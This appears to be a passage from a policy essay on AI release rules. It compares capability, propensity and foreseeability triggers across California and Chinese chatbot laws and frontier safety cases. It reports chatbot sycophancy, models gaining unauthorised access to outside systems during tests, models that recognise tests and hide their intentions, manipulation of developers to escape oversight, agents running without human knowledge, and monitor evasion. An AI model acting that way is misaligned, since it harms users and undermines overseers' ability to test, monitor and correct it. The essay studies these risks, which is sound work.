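The word "capable" causes the difficulty, because any competent chatbot can flatter a child, and one that does so once in a million replies is still capable of it. No practical test could prove a chatbot incapable of it. If an operator tested a million independent conversations and found no cases, the rule of three would still allow a rate of three per million. A court might have read "foreseeably" more generously, to mean behaviour that an operator should expect in normal use, but operators could not have counted on that.

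A technology industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association made a similar objection, arguing that companies could comply only by banning everyone under 18 from general-purpose AI. Weight-loss tips that help most people might encourage disordered eating in a child with an illness the chatbot had no information about. The coalition also argued that judging whether a reply puts a user's beliefs ahead of the facts is often subjective.

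The bill's supporters replied that general assistants also have features designed to build relationships, and that these features increase the risk of children becoming attached. The legislature's analysis called the list of behaviours narrow and closed. It also noted that the bill covered only chatbots that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship, for example by remembering personal details and asking unprompted questions about feelings. The definition was meant to include general-purpose chatbots that do this, such as the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used.

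Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He supported its goal but thought that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether, and that minors need to learn to use AI safely. He promised to work on another bill the following year. His concern was reasonable, given how literally the standard could be read. Companies could have met a limit on how often a chatbot behaves badly, or a duty to take reasonable precautions.

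### What California requires now

SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), is much narrower. An operator can't let users talk to a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It must also tell people that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. For users it knows to be minors, it must give reminders to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They don't have to test for flattery or dependence before release.

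In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's organisation that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after other campaigners objected to its content and the process, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Legislators then built on the proposal in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, as the California Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

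The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), replaces AB 1064's near-absolute standard with a duty to assess and reduce risks. From 1 July 2027, an operator must do a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the operator's evaluations and cite the benchmarks and research it consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. The operator must then take measures that reasonably reduce any "reasonably foreseeable" risk it identified, including the risk of severe psychological or emotional harm to a child.

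If an operator allows children to use the chatbot, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from

- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to have feelings or a special understanding of the child.

These are propensities, and the law covers them whether or not the model has advanced capabilities. By default, children can use an operator's companion chatbots for only an hour at a time and two hours a day, without notifications or lasting memory. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages has to apply the children's protections to everyone.

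The flattering update would probably violate this law, which requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery even if the operator decides that the update doesn't need a new risk assessment. An operator might argue that it doesn't need one because a "substantial modification" must materially change the chatbot's "functionality or performance", and a change of tone changes neither. The EU Code avoids this argument by naming propensities explicitly.

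The law still allows weak testing. It requires a summary of "any evaluation" of each harm but sets no minimum for what the evaluation must include. It also refers to severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", so an operator might argue that it need not prepare for an unusually vulnerable child. An earlier version required operators to consider data from actual use, differences between age groups and the known vulnerabilities of children, but the final text does not. Legislators also removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk to minors, which would have given prosecutors a more direct argument against releasing a dangerous chatbot.

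Independent audits partly make up for this. Existing chatbots need one by January 2029, and later ones need one before release. Operators must also get an audit before releasing a substantial modification if their own assessment shows that it increases the risk to children. The requirement for modifications is a clear pre-release trigger based on foreseeable harm, but it gives operators a reason to conclude that the risk has not increased. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including many makers of companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032.

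Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent failure to prevent flattery affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm from some violations, including failure to take reasonable measures against flattery, but not over a missing risk assessment alone. They can sue over emotional harm only if the child suffered serious distress.

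The law applies to any chatbot that fits California's definition of a companion, which includes being "capable of meeting a user's social needs". General assistants can probably fit this definition, whatever their makers call them. But the law protects adults much less than children, unless the operator applies the children's rules to everyone.

### China's rules for human-like services

China's rules cover adults as well. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the authorities identified emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks of companion apps. China therefore names dependence directly as a reason for regulation, whereas the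 EU Code covers it only through broader categories.

Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that China's measures on human-like AI interaction services limit how these services behave and make providers liable for breaking the rules. The services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional reactions or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). These limits apply to a model's output, so a provider can break them with a model of ordinary capability.

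The measures apply to public services that simulate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). The final version is narrower than the December 2025 draft and leaves out customer service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* (2026).

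That is sensible for a bot that tracks parcels, but less so for a general model. A company may sell an assistant for writing emails and find that thousands of people talk to it every night about their marriages. Whether the rules cover that assistant could depend on whether regulators consider its marketed purpose or its actual use. If they consider use, the provider may not learn that the rules apply until people have started to depend on the assistant.

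## Combining the three triggers

Regulators have begun to combine rules about what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its developer could have foreseen. Whether this works better than a single trigger depends on the errors each trigger produces.

### What each trigger gets wrong

| Trigger | Harmful releases it lets through | Harmless releases it blocks | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
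| Demonstrated capability | A chatbot of ordinary skill that flatters upset users | A skilled persuader that almost never manipulates anyone | Elicit weakly, or set the threshold out of reach |
| Measured propensity | A model that misbehaves only in situations nobody tested | A model that misbehaves only in far-fetched tests | Test easy conversations, or choose the limit after seeing the result |
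| Foreseeable propensity | A model with a fault that nobody had described before | An update that resembles a past failure but turns out fine | Avoid research and written warnings, or define the risk very narrowly |

A propensity trigger based on an average is especially easy to game. In figures quoted by Willison, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. With a 10% limit, the model would pass on average but far exceed the limit on both subjects. Separate limits for each kind of conversation would avoid this, provided someone chooses the kinds before the results come in.

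A developer can also leave the limit unstated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own, but did not specify how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against that conclusion. METR classed the omission as minor, but without a limit set in advance, almost any result can count as a pass.

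The simplest ways of combining the triggers don't solve these problems. Suppose each trigger misses 30% of harmful releases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If any one trigger can hold a release, only 2.7% of harmful releases get through, but the developer also holds 14% of harmless ones. If a hold requires all three triggers, the developer holds almost no harmless releases, but 66% of harmful ones get through. In practice the errors overlap. A developer who never thought about emotional conversations won't test them or have any written reason to worry about them.

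### When to hold a release

A simple rule is to hold a release when the probability of harm times the size of the harm exceeds the cost of delay:

$$p \times L > C$$

This is Learned Hand's negligence formula with delay as the precaution. It assumes the developer can use the delay to find and fix the problem.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in spring 2025. In a typical week, the current version harms 0.01% of them in some way, or 50,000 people. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update will raise this share to 0.05%. That would harm 200,000 more people a week, so the expected increase is 10% of that, or 20,000 people a week.

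To compare this with the cost of delay, the developer has to put a dollar value on the harm and estimate how long a bad update would stay in use. Suppose a week of harm to one person counts as $100 and the delay costs $5 million. The table shows the expected harm in millions of dollars. Figures are in bold where the developer should hold the update.

| Probability that the update is harmful | Withdrawn after 1 week | Withdrawn after 10 weeks | Withdrawn after a year |
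|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 2 | **10.4** |
| 10% | 2 | **20** | **104** |
| 50% | **10** | **100** | **520** |

At a probability of 10%, the developer should release the update only if it expects to withdraw a bad version within 2.5 weeks. If the delay costs $50 million, that limit rises to 25 weeks.

How soon a developer withdraws a bad update depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the problem. Users spotted the earlier flattery problem in GPT-4o within a weekend, and OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the previous version. If users had grown more dependent on a model for six months before anyone noticed, a developer could restore the old one just as quickly, but most of the harm would already have happened. Withdrawal also doesn't help someone who has already quit a job on a chatbot's advice.

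The $100 is the weakest number in the example. A developer that chose $10 instead could leave a 10% risk in place for 25 weeks, and the people who bear the harm have no say in the figure. A company can also inflate the cost of delay by counting all the revenue it loses while it waits. The loss to users is a better measure, and it can be large if the update also improves how the model responds to people in crisis. These are good reasons for someone outside the company to check the inputs.

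Each kind of evidence affects a different part of the calculation. Foreseeability supplies the starting probability, since a new reward for user approval makes 10% a more reasonable guess than 0.1%. A propensity test then changes that probability. Suppose the test catches 80% of harmful updates and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, as in the negligence example. After a clean result, the probability falls to

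$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\%$$

and the developer can release the update if it expects to catch any problem within about 11 weeks. After a warning, the probability rises to 64%. The expected harm is then $12.8 million in the first week alone, so the developer should hold. Capability mainly affects the size of the harm, because a more persuasive model does more damage when it misbehaves.

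The rule is less useful for catastrophes, because nobody can estimate their probability well and the developer can't reverse them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends accepting only lower probabilities for more severe outcomes, as aviation regulators do, and gives 0.1% as an example of a maximum probability of catastrophe while a system is in use. A fixed maximum is stricter than the rule above because no loss from delay can justify exceeding it.

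### Giving each kind of evidence a job

A more promising combination uses capability to decide how deeply to test a model, foreseeability to require tests for known kinds of behaviour, and measured propensity to decide whether to release it. A false alarm about a foreseeable problem then leads to an unnecessary test rather than a blocked release.

Under this arrangement, the developer would test the persuasive model from earlier at length with hostile and commercial instructions. The developer would also test the flattering update in emotional conversations, having had reason to expect flattery, and the 10% rate of flattery found there would block the update's release. For everyday harms such as dependence, which require no special skill, the depth of testing should instead depend on how many people use the model and how personal their conversations are.

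Existing proposals use the triggers differently. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that mainly follows the EU Code. Like the Code, it bases risk tiers on capabilities and requires a full reassessment after a material change in propensities. Propensities also help the developer choose which further risks to analyse. The developer runs lighter tests after every training phase except the first, and before giving the model new tools. That schedule would have prompted a test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, though testers would still have needed a reason to look for flattery. METR says the template doesn't represent what it would recommend in the absence of regulatory requirements.

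Anthropic's risk reports come closer to using all three kinds of evidence, although they concern sabotage by a model rather than harm to lonely users. The company tried the method in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), when no release decision depended on it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applies it to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company made available only to a limited group of customers. The update starts from the premise that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds.

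Anthropic judged whether Mythos Preview would attempt sabotage by testing its behaviour, drawing on experience with earlier models and reviewing what its training rewarded. The last two provide evidence about what a developer could foresee. Anthropic judged whether an attempt would succeed by examining its own monitoring and security, and the model's ability to act in secret. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

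### Can good behaviour justify releasing a dangerous model?

Clymer and colleagues explain four arguments for an AI system's safety by comparing the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't steal it (inability), may be in jail (control) or may be someone who wouldn't steal it (trustworthiness). The fourth argument, deference, relies on the word of a trusted security chief, a role that an AI adviser might one day play. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as AI became more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and warned that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed other arguments.

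A trustworthiness argument relies on propensity. The developer shows that the model behaves well wherever testers can check, then argues that it will continue to do so after release. Clymer and colleagues saw two main obstacles. Some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may be too rare to turn up in tests, and conditions after release may differ from test conditions. They thought overcoming them for advanced systems would probably require fundamental research advances.

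*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that Balesni and colleagues (2024) assumed the AI was misaligned and declined to argue from its good behaviour. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that manipulates its developer's employees to escape oversight. Testers can stage an opportunity for such a model to misbehave, or check its training records for manipulative behaviour that training penalised. But a model that recognises it is being tested or trained could behave well. The paper concludes that, for highly capable models, this evidence can support arguments from inability and control but can't replace them.

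The relevant behaviour can be very rare. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. At a rate of three in 141,000, a test of 10,000 runs would find no incidents 81% of the time.

An argument for relying on propensity is that a low rate of attempts reduces risk, and this reduction multiplies with those from other protections. If a model attempts sabotage in one task in 100,000 and monitoring stops 99% of attempts, one task in 10 million ends in successful sabotage. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't rule out any route to harm from Mythos Preview just by limiting the model's opportunities to cause it, so it had to rely partly on the model's good behaviour.

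But multiplying the two estimates is only safe if they aren't likely to be wrong for the same reason. A model that can recognise tests and hide its intentions will make the rate of attempts look lower than it is, and it may also be better at evading monitors. The propensity case therefore depends on an inability claim, that the model can't hide its intentions in this way. METR was uncertain about that claim for Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence no developer has before a model's first release.

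Later events have made the propensity case harder to accept. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to a news story on Webull, the company said its arguments would probably still support the lower rating, but it was less certain because of recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. METR studied the most capable internal models at four companies and found, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without human knowledge, at least on a small scale.

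Arguments based on capability and control have also had problems. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment, reports that in August Anthropic's best task-based tests for that risk could no longer distinguish between stronger models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also discovered it had run that many chats with contractors without the filters. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

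On this evidence, low measured propensity alone shouldn't justify releasing a model capable of catastrophe. It can reasonably contribute to the decision if the developer also has strong monitoring, limits access and can show that the model can't fool the tests.

### Harms that are widespread and mostly reversible

The answer is different for flattery and mild dependence, because only the model's good behaviour can protect users from them. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) conclude that developers cannot rely on a model's inability to cause harm, or on external controls, to make psychologically sensitive conversations safe. Any chatbot can give a harmful reply, and filters miss gradual harm. A developer must therefore argue that the model can be trusted.

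Williams, Zannone and Mateen propose that developers demonstrate "alignment plausibility" by showing that a product's values, training and oversight are all consistent with good outcomes. The proposal draws on medicine, where a company seeking approval reports a treatment's results and explains why it should work. Such an explanation would help in assessing dependence because direct evidence takes so long to gather. But they illustrate the idea only with a fictional therapy product, and they accept that the science needed to check such claims is immature. It is also easy to put good values in writing, and OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

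A low rate can be good enough for harms such as flattery. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a harmfully flattering reply, 500 million conversations contain 5,000 of them, which a developer can find, study and reduce. The same rate would be unacceptable for catastrophes. Releasing a model in stages also works better for flattery, because the developer can stop the release if the rate rises. Clymer and colleagues warn that many AI systems may misbehave at once without any such warning sign.

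A companion chatbot can contribute to irreversible harm, such as a suicide. A release rule therefore needs a separate, much stricter limit on replies that encourage self-harm, so that a good average score on flattery can't offset them.

### Making foreseeability concrete

The release rule can use facts that anyone with access to the records can check, instead of the term "foreseeable". Critics can fairly object that the term is too vague for a release rule, since a developer and a regulator could argue about it for months.

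| Fact on record before release | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reward signal | Training starts to use thumbs-up ratings | Test for behaviour that the new signal could reward |
| Documented precedent | Studies or incidents involving similar models | Test for the same kind of behaviour |
| New feature or group of users | Long-term memory, or access for teenagers | Repeat earlier tests under the new conditions |
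| Written concern from a tester | A note that the model seems too eager to please | Investigate before launch |

The developer could not release the model until it had run any missing test. Several of these facts were on record before the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI would have had to test for sycophancy, which would probably have delayed the launch by days. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI instead told testers to focus on tone and style, without explicitly asking them to look for sycophancy.

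Checks of this kind are practical, because Anthropic already does something similar. Before training Mythos Preview, it scanned the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating and for incentives to seek power, though it admits that it missed some problematic tasks. Anthropic told METR that for Opus 4.6, the scan for power-seeking failed to run on 4% of the training environments. A basic human review found nothing more worrying in those environments than in the rest.

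Researchers disagree about how far to turn safety arguments into fixed requirements. Clymer and colleagues favour hard standards where possible because such standards are more objective. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that a safety case should stay flexible, and warn against "paper safety", in which a document serves only to rubber-stamp a decision. They also argue that careful engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft engine safe, and that a lack of crashes in testing is not enough. The table fits that view fairly well, since it requires developers to examine a change in rewards when they make it. It would become paper safety if developers treated it as complete.

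Developers could still try to avoid the requirements by describing a new reward as a minor adjustment or by discouraging testers from putting concerns in writing. Documented precedents are harder to avoid because outsiders publish many of them. But nobody would have predicted emergent misalignment from a list of known warning signs, so the rule also needs a short, open-ended test after every round of training.
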